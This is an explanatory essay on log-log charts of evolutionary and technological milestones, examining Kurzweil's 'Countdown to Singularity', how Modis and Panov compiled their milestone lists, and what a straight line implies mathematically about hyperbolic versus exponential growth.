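# Log-Log Plots of Evolutionary and Technological History: Does a Straight Line Show Super-Exponential Growth?

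## Graphs that show history speeding up

Log-log plots of evolutionary and technological history show major events, from the first living things to the World Wide Web, on axes where every step multiplies by ten. People who draw them argue that change on Earth has been speeding up in a regular way for billions of years. The best-known example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The "Singularity" is Kurzweil's name for a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it in the first half of the 21st century.

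Each point on the chart is a milestone, an event that a compiler picked as a major turning point in the history of life, society or technology. The horizontal axis, time before present, shows how many years ago each milestone happened, from ten billion at the left to ten at the right. The vertical axis, time to next event, shows how many years passed before the following milestone. The origin of life is at the upper left, nearly four billion years ago, and the next milestone, complex cells, came two billion years later. The personal computer is at the lower right, and the Web followed it after only fourteen years. The points in between include the Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal body plans more than 500 million years ago), mammals, primates, upright walking, *Homo sapiens*, agriculture, writing, printing and the industrial revolution. The points fall near a straight line that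 slopes down from left to right. Kurzweil calls it "reasonably straight" and takes it to show continual acceleration.

Both axes of the chart are in years. The chart shows how much time passed between one chosen event and the next, not how much life, knowledge or technology there was at any date. In the text, Kurzweil names order and complexity as the quantities that are growing exponentially.

### Logarithmic axes

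The logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives the number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of a billion is 9. A logarithmic axis spaces numbers by their logarithms, so moving a centimetre along it multiplies the value by a fixed factor, whereas on an ordinary axis it adds a fixed amount, such as a thousand years. The stretch from 10 years to 100 is therefore as long as the stretch from one billion years to ten billion, although the first covers 90 years and the second nine billion.

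A logarithmic time axis stretches the recent past. On an ordinary axis one metre long that covers four billion years, the last 300,000 years, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, take up less than a tenth of a millimetre. On Kurzweil's horizontal axis, they take up half the width. The present can't appear on a logarithmic axis because it is zero years ago, and no power of ten equals zero. Whoever draws the chart therefore has to choose a year to count back from and a point before that year at which to end the axis.

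Two kinds of graph use logarithmic axes. A lin-log plot has ordinary time along the bottom and a logarithmic vertical axis. Exponential growth makes a straight line on it, since a quantity that doubles every year climbs the same distance every year. A log-log plot has two logarithmic axes. A straight line on it means a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square always quadruples its area.

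"Countdown to Singularity" is a log-log plot. Two billion years is about half the age of life, and fourteen years is about half the age that the personal computer had reached in 2005. Because the proportion is about the same, one straight line can pass near both points. Kurzweil also prints the same milestones with a linear horizontal axis, which makes the straight line disappear. Everything since the first primates crowds into roughly the last two per cent of the width, and the points drop steeply down the right-hand edge. He thinks this version shows the acceleration more dramatically but hides the details.

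### Three kinds of growth

"Speeding up" can mean several things, and the differences matter a good deal for what comes next.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time never changes. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially, so the doublings come faster and faster, but the quantity is still finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth follows 1/(*t*\* − *t*), where *t* is the time and *t*\* is the singularity date, the fixed date at which the curve becomes infinite. It can be recognized by its doubling times, each of which is half as long as the one before (ThatsMaths, *A Simple Growth Function*, 2013). Super-exponential growth is any growth faster than exponential, including both double-exponential and hyperbolic growth.

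The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and take ten years to reach 2. The exponential one keeps doubling every ten years. The growth rate of the double-exponential one doubles every ten years. The hyperbolic one reaches its singularity at year 20.

| Size reached | Exponential (year) | Double-exponential (year) | Hyperbolic (year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15.8 | 15 |
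| 8 | 30 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 23.2 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 34.6 | 19.98 |
| 1,048,576 | 200 | 43.9 | 19.99998 |
| Infinity | never | never | 20 |

The hyperbolic column ends at year 20 because its doubling times, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, never add up to more than 20. The double-exponential doubling times also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, so that column never ends. The two columns are less than a year apart up to a size of 4. Someone with rough data from the first fifteen years could hardly tell them apart, even though the hyperbolic one ends five years later.

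In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the size. The quantity in the table's example grows at 5 per cent a year when its size is 1, 10 per cent at size 2 and 20 per cent at size 4. No real quantity can keep growing this way indefinitely. ThatsMaths also describes the logistic curve, which the Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst used to correct Thomas Malthus's exponential model of population. On this curve, the population grows exponentially at first, then levels off as it nears the most that its environment can sustain.

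Kurzweil uses all three kinds of growth in his book. He describes technological change in general as "exponential" and the growth of information technology as "double" exponential. To explain the word "singularity", he plots 1/*x*, a hyperbola that grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. But he adds that the growth rates of technology will stay finite, though extraordinarily large, which rules out true hyperbolic growth.

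### The argument built on the chart

Laid out in order, the case runs as follows.

1. The milestones on the chart are the major events in the history of life and technology. Kurzweil grants that the selection reflects his own view, but holds that the straight line does not depend on it. In support he prints a second chart that pools fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and a third with 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis distilled from such lists.
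2. The gaps between milestones shrink towards the present.
3. The shrinkage follows a single law from biology to technology. The line shows no obvious break where genes give way to tools, and Kurzweil describes biological evolution as leading directly into human-directed development.
4. The law will continue. To the objection that change must at some point become too fast for human beings to follow, Kurzweil replies that machine intelligence will take over the work and keep the trend going.

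These claims need very different kinds of support. Subtracting the dates on a fixed list is enough to show that the gaps between events shrink. Whether the list includes the major events is a matter of judgment, and pooling many lists averages out the quirks of individual compilers but does not remove a bias they all share. A single law for genes and machines requires a cause that operates in both. Even if such a law has held for four billion years, it could fail in the next forty unless its cause lasts.

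Four years earlier, Kurzweil (2001) had offered a cause in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that evolution works by positive feedback, in which the more capable methods from one stage help build the next, so each stage arrives sooner. DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, and evolution then produced a species that could reason and grip objects. That species made tools and used them to make better ones. As a method becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, from which Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate itself also grows. Each method eventually runs out of potential and another replaces it, a change Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift.

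His evidence for the second level was a lin-log plot of computing speed per thousand dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards instead of lying on a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The plot uses measured speeds and prices, but for the longer history the essay lists round durations: billions of years for the first cells, tens of millions for the major shifts of the Cambrian, hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*, a century or two per paradigm shift by the year 1000, and a few years per shift at the time of writing.

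The essay also contains Kurzweil's most repeated figure, that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The figure rests on his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which makes it 1,024 times its starting value after a century but never infinite. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives a total of roughly 20,000 years.

### Earlier laws of acceleration

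The idea that history speeds up is about a century older than the chart. The American historian Henry Adams proposed it in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. Adams used coal to measure the movement of society. He roughly estimated that the world's coal output, counted as useful power, doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He tested this rate on the ocean steamer, which had engines of 30,000 horsepower in 1905. Halving that figure for every ten years back gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which was close enough for his purposes.

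So far this is ordinary exponential growth. Adams had no statistics for the years before 1820, so he supposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, and perhaps the same back to 1400. He treated any earlier movement as too slight to measure. Longer doubling times in the past make the whole curve super-exponential, but these were guesses. That didn't trouble Adams, who wrote that "theory may assume what it likes", since the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration. He expected every American who lived into the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

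A few years later, Adams used dates instead of coal. In an essay dated January 1, 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting, in years, the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Extending the mechanical phase to 2000 would move the end only to about 2025. Adams considered it equally possible that thought would settle into an indefinitely long stationary period instead of exploding.

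Adams's phases already form a sequence of shrinking intervals that leads to a date, but their lengths depend on the unit of time, because each is the square root of the one before. Counted in years, a phase of 300 years is followed by an electric phase of about seventeen years. Counted in days, the same 300 years are 109,575 days, and the square root is 331 days, or about eleven months. Kurzweil's chart does not have this problem, because a straight line on a log-log plot stays straight in any unit.

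The word "singularity" entered this discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article on his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers, including Kurzweil, quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation. Kurzweil also reads it as saying that progress is exponential, although Ulam mentions no curve, rate or date.

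In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population. François Meyer, a French writer on the acceleration of evolution, discussed population and the economy in *The dynamics of long-term growth* (Meyer and Vallée, 1975), published in a forecasting journal. In the same decade, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized cosmic history with the Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the age of the universe into a single year. One second of that year represents between four and five centuries, and all of written history fits into about the last dozen seconds of December 31. The calendar has a linear time axis, so recent events crowd together at the end, as they do in the second version of Kurzweil's chart. Kurzweil used the calendar's dates as one of his fifteen lists. In 1983, another astronomer, Gerald Hawkins, fitted an equation to five great changes of world view, starting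 with the invention of imagery. The equation gave dates for further changes in 2021, 2045 and 2051, converging on 2053.

### The chart and the singularity movement

By 2005 there was already an argument for a coming explosion of machine intelligence that did not rely on history. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea in 1993, calling it the technological singularity. Both arguments start from a machine that did not yet exist, so a reader who doubted that anyone would build it had no reason to accept their conclusion.

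Kurzweil's chart let the argument for self-improving machines start from history. If the gaps between milestones have shrunk for four billion years, something has to produce the next, shorter gaps, and human brains are too slow to do it. Machines that improve their own design could. Kurzweil writes that such a cycle is "exactly what is predicted by the formula for continued acceleration". Artificial intelligence then continues a line that already runs through cells, primates and printing, and anyone who doubts the forecast has to explain why the line should stop. But if the line is straight because of how people pick events, the past doesn't support the forecast, which again rests on Good's reasoning alone.

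The book addressed a movement as well as the general public. Kurzweil uses the word "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. In his talk *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), given that September at the Herbst Theatre, he showed an audience of 650 a series of graphs of exponential growth, from transistor prices to gene sequencing. He remarked that singularitarians thought him somewhat conservative because he expected a "soft takeoff", a gradual transition to superhuman intelligence, while others expected a sudden one. He still gave definite dates. The book predicts that by the end of the 2020s computers will pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine's intelligence can be distinguished from a human's.

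## How the lists of milestones were made

Kurzweil drew "Countdown to Singularity" from about twenty developments that he selected himself. He offers the next two charts, one of fifteen pooled lists and one of the canonical milestones, as evidence that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events." He says that disagreements about dates only thicken the line in the pooled chart.

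The lists are less varied than a reader might expect from fifteen. Theodore Modis had already collected twelve of them. Another is by Richard Coren, who wrote a book on evolution as the growth of information, and the last two are labelled "Modis 2002" and "Modis 2003". "Modis 2003" is probably the set of canonical milestones that Modis published in the magazine *The Futurist* that year, and so an average of the other lists, plotted beside them.

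Kurzweil's own selection is harder to check. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev found that chart the more convincing one, but he couldn't trace the source of its data, so he analysed the canonical milestones instead. The verifiable evidence for a straight line therefore comes largely from Modis's work.

### Thirteen lists

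Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, searched for a mathematical law that governs complexity from the Big Bang to the present. He began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists by other people. He kept twelve of these lists, added one of his own, and printed all thirteen in an appendix.

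The longest of the thirteen lists is Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, with 47 events. Others come from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, university websites, a *Scientific American* article on the early universe and several works on human origins. Two come from the proceedings of a 1991 symposium in Los Angeles. The biochemist Paul Boyer, who won a Nobel Prize in 1997, wrote a list for Modis.

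Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Modis argues that the other compilers answered the same question indirectly, since they chose these events from a great many. This argument is reasonable for the *Britannica*'s table of "important events in the history of life". It is less convincing for the list he adapted from a chart in *From Lucy to Language*, which consists of fourteen human ancestors and relatives in order of age. Another list he compiled, from *The First Humans*, includes a fossil upper jaw from Samburu in Kenya.

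A compiler's profession also affects which events they choose. Fourteen of the 23 dated events listed by Boyer, a biochemist, are more than two billion years old, and most of these concern the chemistry of the early Earth and its first organisms. He lists nothing between the first plants with stems and roots, 400 million years ago, and the first humans, 2.6 million years ago, so dinosaurs, mammals and primates are missing. Modis left out Boyer's last two entries, that human activities devastate the environment and that humans disappear, as futuristic.

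The lists also cover very different stretches of time. The fourteen human ancestors and relatives fall within 4.4 million years, with an average gap of about 330,000 years. The *Scientific American* list has 23 events over 20 billion years, with an average gap of about 900 million. Most compilers named between 12 and 25 events, whatever period they covered, so lists about recent periods have short gaps. Plotting them with lists about the whole universe would produce a downward slope even if the events in each list were evenly spaced. Modis scaled the lists so that each contributes the same total complexity over the same period. This corrects for compilers who name more events, but not for periods that attract more specialists.

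The gaps within a single list do not always shrink. In the *Britannica* list, amphibians appear 370 million years ago and the first insects ten million years later. The gaps then tend to get longer, up to the 74 million years between the first flowering plants and the mass extinction of 66 million years ago. The list therefore shows a slowdown over those 300 million years, and acceleration only over a much longer span.

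Modis also assigned the precise years for the lists from Sagan, the museum and Boyer, which together contain 90 dates, nearly a third of the total. His dates for Sagan's list produce two flat stretches when time to next event is plotted on the vertical axis. Fifteen events in a row, from the first worms to the first hominids, are one calendar day apart, or about 41 million years. Eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, are one calendar second apart, or about 475 years. Modis noticed the problem and remarked that Sagan seemed to report on each unit of the calendar in turn instead of following the spacing of the events. The calendar format also puts the extinction of the dinosaurs 120 million years ago, almost twice as far back as the museum's 65 million.

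Modis gives two reasons for including a list of his own. After so much research, he felt well placed to compile a complete one, and he needed data on the twentieth century, which the other compilers had neglected. He acknowledges that the twelve other lists influenced his choices. His list matters most for recent milestones. Apart from entries for the present day, only his list and Boyer's include anything later than Galileo. The two latest canonical milestones come from Modis alone. One covers DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and the other covers the Internet and the human genome. They are 45 years apart, one of the shortest gaps in the series.

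The total number of dates is uncertain. Modis gives 302, but the lists in his appendix add up to 283, excluding Boyer's two entries about the future. Kurzweil gives 203, and he says in his endnotes that Modis used many lists to avoid selection bias.

### From several hundred dates to 28 milestones

Even when compilers included the same event, they often dated it differently. *Homo sapiens* appears 1.7 million years ago in one list, 500,000 in another, 200,000 in a third and 100,000 in two more. The dates for the Big Bang range from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Modis assumed that the lists had many milestones in common and that combining them would greatly reduce the uncertainty.

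He put all the dates into a histogram, a chart that counts how many values fall into each interval, or "bucket". He tried buckets of equal width in several sizes, then settled on buckets that widen logarithmically into the past, chosen so that each received one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of one canonical milestone and the spread around it as the margin of error. Some of the most recent peaks contained only one date and so had no spread, and he says he "arbitrarily" assigned them the average error.

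The widths of the buckets determine what counts as one event, though Modis does not consider the buckets arbitrary, because he saw the pattern when he plotted the dates. The canonical milestone at 430 million years ago covers the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, plants on land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. In the museum's and the *Britannica*'s lists, these run from about 550 million to 340 million years ago. A bucket of the same width ending today would contain everything from the first mammals to the Internet. Instead, the last 540 years have five milestones, each of which also covers other events: the Renaissance, the industrial revolution, modern physics, the transistor and the Internet.

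The resulting series is very regular. In the version Kurzweil plotted, which leaves out the Big Bang, each milestone is between a quarter and two-thirds as old as the one before. The only exception is the Internet, which is a tenth as old as the transistor. A steady ratio like this makes a straight line on a log-log plot, and buckets that widen by a steady ratio help to produce that line.

Averaging also produces dates that match no real event. One milestone, dated 54.6 million years ago, combines the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs with the first primates, and Kurzweil notes that this is too recent for the extinction. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), which reprints the 28 milestones, explains that most are averages of clustered events, so some, such as the asteroid, may look misdated. It also puts the "first use of tools" with the first mammals,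 birds and dinosaurs, 210 million years ago, which must be a mistake.

The canonical set dates a milestone called "techniques for starting fire" to 19,200 years ago, but Modis's own list puts these techniques at 10,000 years ago, together with agriculture. The nearest date in the thirteen lists is 19,000 years ago (forty seconds before midnight on Sagan's calendar), and it is for the invention of agriculture. The canonical set also includes agriculture at 11,000 years ago, so one event with two dates seems to have been counted as two milestones.

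### How gaps became complexity

Dates alone do not measure complexity, and Modis admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of it or a practical way to measure it. He starts from importance instead. In his view, a milestone is more important the more complexity it adds, and also the longer the world then stays unchanged:

importance = complexity × duration

"Complexity" here means the increase that the milestone brings, and "duration" is the time to next event. Modis then assumes that all milestones are equally important. If *I* is their shared importance and Δ*T* is the gap that follows a milestone, the increase in complexity is

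Δ*C* = *I* / Δ*T*

The formula calculates the complexity a milestone adds from the length of the gap alone, so halving the gap doubles the complexity, whatever the event was. It does not include the number of genes, cell types, words or machines. In Modis's table of future milestones, for example, a complexity of 0.0265 goes with a wait of 38 years, and 0.0265 is about one divided by 38. The gap after the Cambrian milestone is 220 million years, and the gap after the milestone for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy is 45 years. According to the formula, the second milestone added almost five million times as much complexity as the first. A graph of complexity against milestone number plots the inverse of the gaps, so it isn't separate evidence that complexity has grown.

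The conclusion depends on the assumption that all the milestones are equally important. If one milestone is a tenth as important as another, and the gap after it is also a tenth as long, the two add the same amount of complexity. Someone who thinks that people overrate recent events can therefore accept every date on the list and still deny that complexity per milestone has risen.

Modis defends the assumption with the 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of all milestones would account for four-fifths of the complexity. He argues that if a compiler keeps only the greatest events, their average importance is large and the differences between them are fairly small. He also says that the assumption is a source of error his statistics do not capture. It cannot be tested independently, because the only measure of importance is the judgment of the people who made the lists.

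An extra entry also changes the numbers for its neighbours. Without "techniques for starting fire", the gap between rock art (35,800 years ago) and agriculture would be 24,800 years. With it, the gap after rock art is 16,600 years, so rock art is counted as adding about 50% more complexity, even though nothing about rock art has changed.

### What counts as a milestone

The canonical milestones include the formation of a galaxy, the first flowering plants, an asteroid impact, the earliest burials, the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Internet. Later historians and scientists have given them all more attention than the events around them, but it is hard to name anything else that they all have more of. Modis knew that the milestones were of different kinds. He hypothesized that one law had operated across cosmic, biological and social change from the very beginning, and he thought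 the success of his fit supported this.

The subject of the list narrows as it approaches the present. The early milestones concern the galaxy, the Earth and all its life. All 19 milestones after the asteroid impact concern apes, humans and human societies. The list omits, for example, the evolution of whales and the spread of grasslands, although both changed life on Earth in the tens of millions of years after the impact.

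The canonical labels for recorded history include Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Greeks, Buddha, Rome, the Muslim conquests, the Renaissance and the French and American revolutions. They omit the Olmecs and the Maya in Central America and the Ch'in and Sung dynasties in China, all of which are on Sagan's list. The series thus follows one path from the universe to the industrial societies of Europe and North America, where most of the compilers lived.

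The choice of milestones and their dates changed in later versions. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses only 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence, which is dated to 2023 along with big data and social media. Fire is now dated to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000. The original set placed *Homo sapiens* before fire, at 555,000 and 325,000 years ago respectively. Modis acknowledges the "inherent subjectivity" of choosing milestones, and says that Nobel laureates and other reputable sources corroborated them.

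*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) omits billions of years of the universe's early history on the grounds that the milestones in that period add too little complexity to affect the final curve. But they add little because the definition of complexity gives a low value to any event followed by a long gap.

Other researchers have reused the canonical dates, sometimes without adjusting them. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) counts back from 2020 instead of 2000 but still lists the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome as five years ago, which would put both in 2015.

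### Panov's biospheric revolutions

The best evidence that the pattern does not depend on Modis is a list that the physicist Panov compiled in Moscow at almost the same time. He wanted to estimate how long chemistry had taken to produce life. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005), he listed what he called biospheric revolutions, counting human civilization as part of the biosphere. The English version has 19, from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950. An earlier Russian version also included a twentieth, the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

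Panov looks for turning points between phases of evolution. At several of these, a dominant group dies out or retreats and another takes its place, as when mammals succeeded the dinosaurs. He admits there is "no exact method" for selecting such events and presents his list as a hypothesis. He also says each date could safely shift by up to 30 per cent.

Larger differences in dates can matter, as with the oxygen crisis, when oxygen from microbes poisoned much of the earlier life. Panov places it 1.5 billion years ago, which is 2.5 billion years after the origin of life and about 0.9 billion years before the Cambrian explosion. In the *Britannica*'s list, oxygen begins to build up 2.5 billion years ago. With that date, the gaps would be 1.5 and 1.9 billion years, so the series would begin by slowing down.

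Korotayev compared the lists for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago. The table below puts his entries side by side where their dates are close.

| Canonical milestones | Years ago | Biospheric revolutions | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | Reptiles take over from amphibians | 235 million |
| First flowering plants | 139 million | – | – |
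| First primates, asteroid impact | 54.6 million | Mammals take over from dinosaurs | 66 million |
| First hominids | 28.5 million | Rapid evolution of apes | 22.5 million |
| First orangutan | 16.5 million | – | – |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | Hominids separate from other apes | 4.4 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | First stone tools | 1.8 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 650,000 |
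| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | Standardized stone tools | 400,000 |
| Differentiation of human DNA types | 200,000 | – | – |

Korotayev considers the correlation between the two lists really weak here. Across their whole length, he finds only one event, the origin of life, that has roughly the same name and date in both. However, the dates in the table are closer than this suggests. Each of Panov's seven revolutions has a canonical milestone within 27 per cent of its date, inside his own 30 per cent margin. Some of these matches could be chance, since there are ten milestones to choose from, but five of the seven pairs also describe much the same development.

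Korotayev checked whether Modis and Panov had compiled their lists independently. Both men told him they had not known of the other's work, and he compared their references. Modis used Western sources in English. Panov's Russian version drew on 30 works: 18 by Russian scientists, nine Western works in translation and three Western originals. None of these was among Modis's sources. Panov's English version does cite the *Britannica*, as Modis did, so Korotayev used the Russian version for his comparison.

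This rules out copying, but authors who never read each other can still learn the same standard account of history. Five of Panov's revolutions mark the start of a standard geological era or period: the Paleozoic, Mesozoic, Cenozoic, Neogene and Quaternary. The next ones follow the archaeologists' sequence of stone tool cultures. Farming, cities, classical antiquity, the Middle Ages, the modern age and industry come next, which is how Russian and Western textbooks divide history. If that account is biased towards the recent past or Europe, both lists will contain the bias.

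Panov's human milestones have a more specific weakness as evidence, because he took them largely from periodizations by the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who had both already concluded that history was accelerating. Panov reports that Diakonov had described an exponential acceleration that pointed to a singularity in the near future. Kapitza had proposed that each phase of human evolution was between two and a half and three times shorter than the one before. Panov estimates this factor at 2.67 for his whole list. He regards this as confirmation of the earlier calculations, although his list draws on the same two sources.

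Korotayev had many complaints about the events, descriptions and dates in both lists. He took the lists seriously only after his regressions gave almost the same curve for each.

### Lists made by a rule

A definition stated in advance might be a better way of choosing milestones than the compiler's judgment. Coren tried this with his 13 "critical transitions", which he based on the transfer of information. A reviewer pointed Modis to the list, and he used it to check his own results.

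Much of Coren's list follows the classification of our species. After the first complex cells, it lists the class of mammals, the superfamily of apes and humans, the family of hominids, the genus *Homo*, early *Homo sapiens* and modern *Homo sapiens*. Kurzweil's own chart includes the same six steps. Each group lies inside the one before, so none can be older than its predecessor. One could make a similar list for the house cat, starting with mammals and continuing through carnivores and the cat family.

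Coren also changes his starting point. He counts back from 2140 to printing and digital computers, which gives 695 and 195 years. Counting back from 2000 would give 555 and 55. On a logarithmic time axis, this change moves computers by more than half a power of ten.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used a stricter rule in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information, such as the joining of genes into chromosomes, the origin of complex cells and human language. After many of these transitions, units that had reproduced separately could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. By this standard, the asteroid, the first mammals, flowering plants and upright walking do not qualify, but colonies of ants and termites do. Some transitions have no single date because they happened more than once. Animals,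 plants and fungi, for example, became multicellular separately.

In 2007, the anthropologist Robert Aunger proposed defining a transition physically, as a system's move from one steady level of energy flow to a higher one. Unlike a rule about genes, this definition can apply to stars and steam engines as well as cells. But someone still has to decide which systems to follow and how large an increase must be to count.

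Rules like these make the choice of milestones easier to dispute, because a critic can ask whether an event meets the definition. But they have not produced a long series of dates that different people would arrive at independently. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's rule is the strictest, and it yields fewer than ten transitions, too few to show whether the gaps between them shrink according to a mathematical law.

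## What a straight line means on each kind of axis

Modis's and Panov's lists differ in many events and dates, but both give a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. Simple algebra shows that such a line means the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically, not exponentially. If the dates followed the line exactly, they would converge on a definite date.

### From the line to a series of dates

Let *x* be the time from a milestone to the end point, the moment from which the chart counts back, and let *d* be the time to next event. A straight line on a log-log plot has the equation

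log *d* = *m* log *x* + *b*

where *m* is the slope and *b* sets the height of the line. The line on Kurzweil's chart falls from left to right only because his time axis runs from large numbers to small ones. From the origin of life to the personal computer, *x* and *d* both become more than 100 million times smaller, so the slope is close to 1.

With a slope of exactly 1, log *d* and log *x* always differ by the same amount, which means that *d* is a fixed fraction of *x*:

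*d* = *kx*

If *k* is 1/2, the next milestone always comes after half of the remaining time. It is nearer to the end point by *d*, so its own distance from the end point is

*x* − *kx* = (1 − *k*)*x*

Each step multiplies the distance to the end point by 1 − *k*, so if the first milestone lies at a distance *T*, the distance after *n* steps is *T*(1 − *k*)ⁿ. The gaps between milestones are *kT*, *kT*(1 − *k*), *kT*(1 − *k*)² and so on. They form a geometric series with ratio 1 − *k*, and their sum is *kT* / (1 − (1 − *k*)) = *T*. Infinitely many milestones therefore fit between the first one and the end point.

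Panov wrote his law directly as a geometric series:

*t*ₙ = *t*\* − *T*/αⁿ

In this formula, *t*ₙ is the date of the *n*th revolution, and α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before. Since α equals 1/(1 − *k*), his value of 2.67 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.63. He calls the series scale-invariant because enlarging a late stretch reproduces an earlier one. If *k* is 1/2, the 4,000 years before the end point, magnified about a million times, look like the four billion years before it.

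To get from gaps to a rate, Korotayev takes the reciprocal of the time to next event. If the next milestone is *d* years away, milestones are arriving at a rate of 1/*d* per year. Writing *y* for this rate and *t*\* − *t* for *x* gives

*y* = 1/(*kx*) = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*), with *C* = 1/*k*

This is hyperbolic growth, in which being ten times closer to the singularity date makes the rate of milestones ten times higher. Korotayev's fit to the canonical milestones puts *C* close to 2. About 200 years before the singularity date, he notes, this gives one milestone per century. About 2,000 years before it, the rate is one per thousand years, and two billion years before it, one per billion years.

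The formula also shows how quickly the rate itself rises:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*²/*C*

When the rate doubles, the speed at which it increases becomes four times as great. In exponential growth, that speed would only double.

In the algebra, *x* is the time before the singularity date, but the published charts plot time before the present or before a year such as 2000. This difference bends the line for recent milestones but hardly affects old ones, where 30 years is negligible next to a million. If the singularity date is 28 years away and *k* is 1/2, the current gap is 14 years, and a plot against time before present levels off at 14 years. Korotayev therefore treats the singularity date, *t*\*, as unknown and looks for the value that fits best.

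A line of slope *m* means that *d* = *kx*ᵐ. If the slope is 0, the gaps never change. With any positive slope, the rate grows without limit as *x* approaches zero, but the slope determines how many milestones fall in each power of ten on the time axis. Only a slope of 1 puts the same number in each. If the slope is above 1, the gaps shrink faster than the remaining time, so each power of ten holds more milestones than the last. If the slope is positive but below 1, each power of ten holds fewer. Eventually one gap is longer than all the time left, so the series passes the end point after a finite number of milestones.

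### Twenty-seven halvings

Suppose that *k* is 1/2 and the first milestone lies four billion years before the end point. Each step then halves the distance to the end point. After 27 steps, the distance is four billion years divided by 2^27 (about 134 million), or about 30 years.

| Halvings | Time before the end point | Time to next event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 billion years | 2 billion years |
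| 5 | 125 million years | 62.5 million years |
| 10 | 3.9 million years | 2 million years |
| 15 | 122,000 years | 61,000 years |
| 20 | 3,800 years | 1,900 years |
| 25 | 119 years | 60 years |
| 27 | 29.8 years | 14.9 years |
| 32 | 11 months | 5.6 months |
| 42 | 8 hours | 4 hours |

The canonical milestones come fairly close to this. There are 24 steps from the origin of life to the milestone for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, which Modis puts 50 years before 2000. Strict halving would take 26. Real events could not follow the formula all the way, because a turning point in world history would have to happen within hours of the previous one, as the last two rows show.

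### Other kinds of acceleration on the same axes

If the rate of milestones grew exponentially, the time to the next event would halve at regular intervals. The table below compares this with the other two laws. Under all three, the gap to the next event is two billion years at four billion years before the end point, and 14 years at 28 years before it, so it halves about 27 times. Under the exponential law, it halves once every 148 million years. In the double-exponential column, the percentage growth rate doubles every 500 million years.

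| Time before the end point | Gap, hyperbolic | Gap, exponential | Gap, double-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion years | 2 billion years | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 500 million years | 250 million years | 146 years | 174,000 years |
| 50 million years | 25 million years | 18 years | 49 years |
| 500,000 years | 250,000 years | 14 years | 14 years |
| 5,000 years | 2,500 years | 14 years | 14 years |
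| 28 years | 14 years | 14 years | 14 years |

Under the exponential law, major turning points would have come every 150 years when trilobites lived in the seas, and every 18 years or so soon after the dinosaurs died out. About 15 million turning points would have occurred by now. On the axes of "Countdown to Singularity", the gaps would fall steeply from the upper left corner and then run almost level, at 14 years, across most of the chart. Korotayev draws an exponential and a hyperbolic curve through the canonical milestones on both lin-log and log-log axes. The exponential is straight on the lin-log plot, where the hyperbola curves upwards, but bends on the log-log plot, where the hyperbola is straight.

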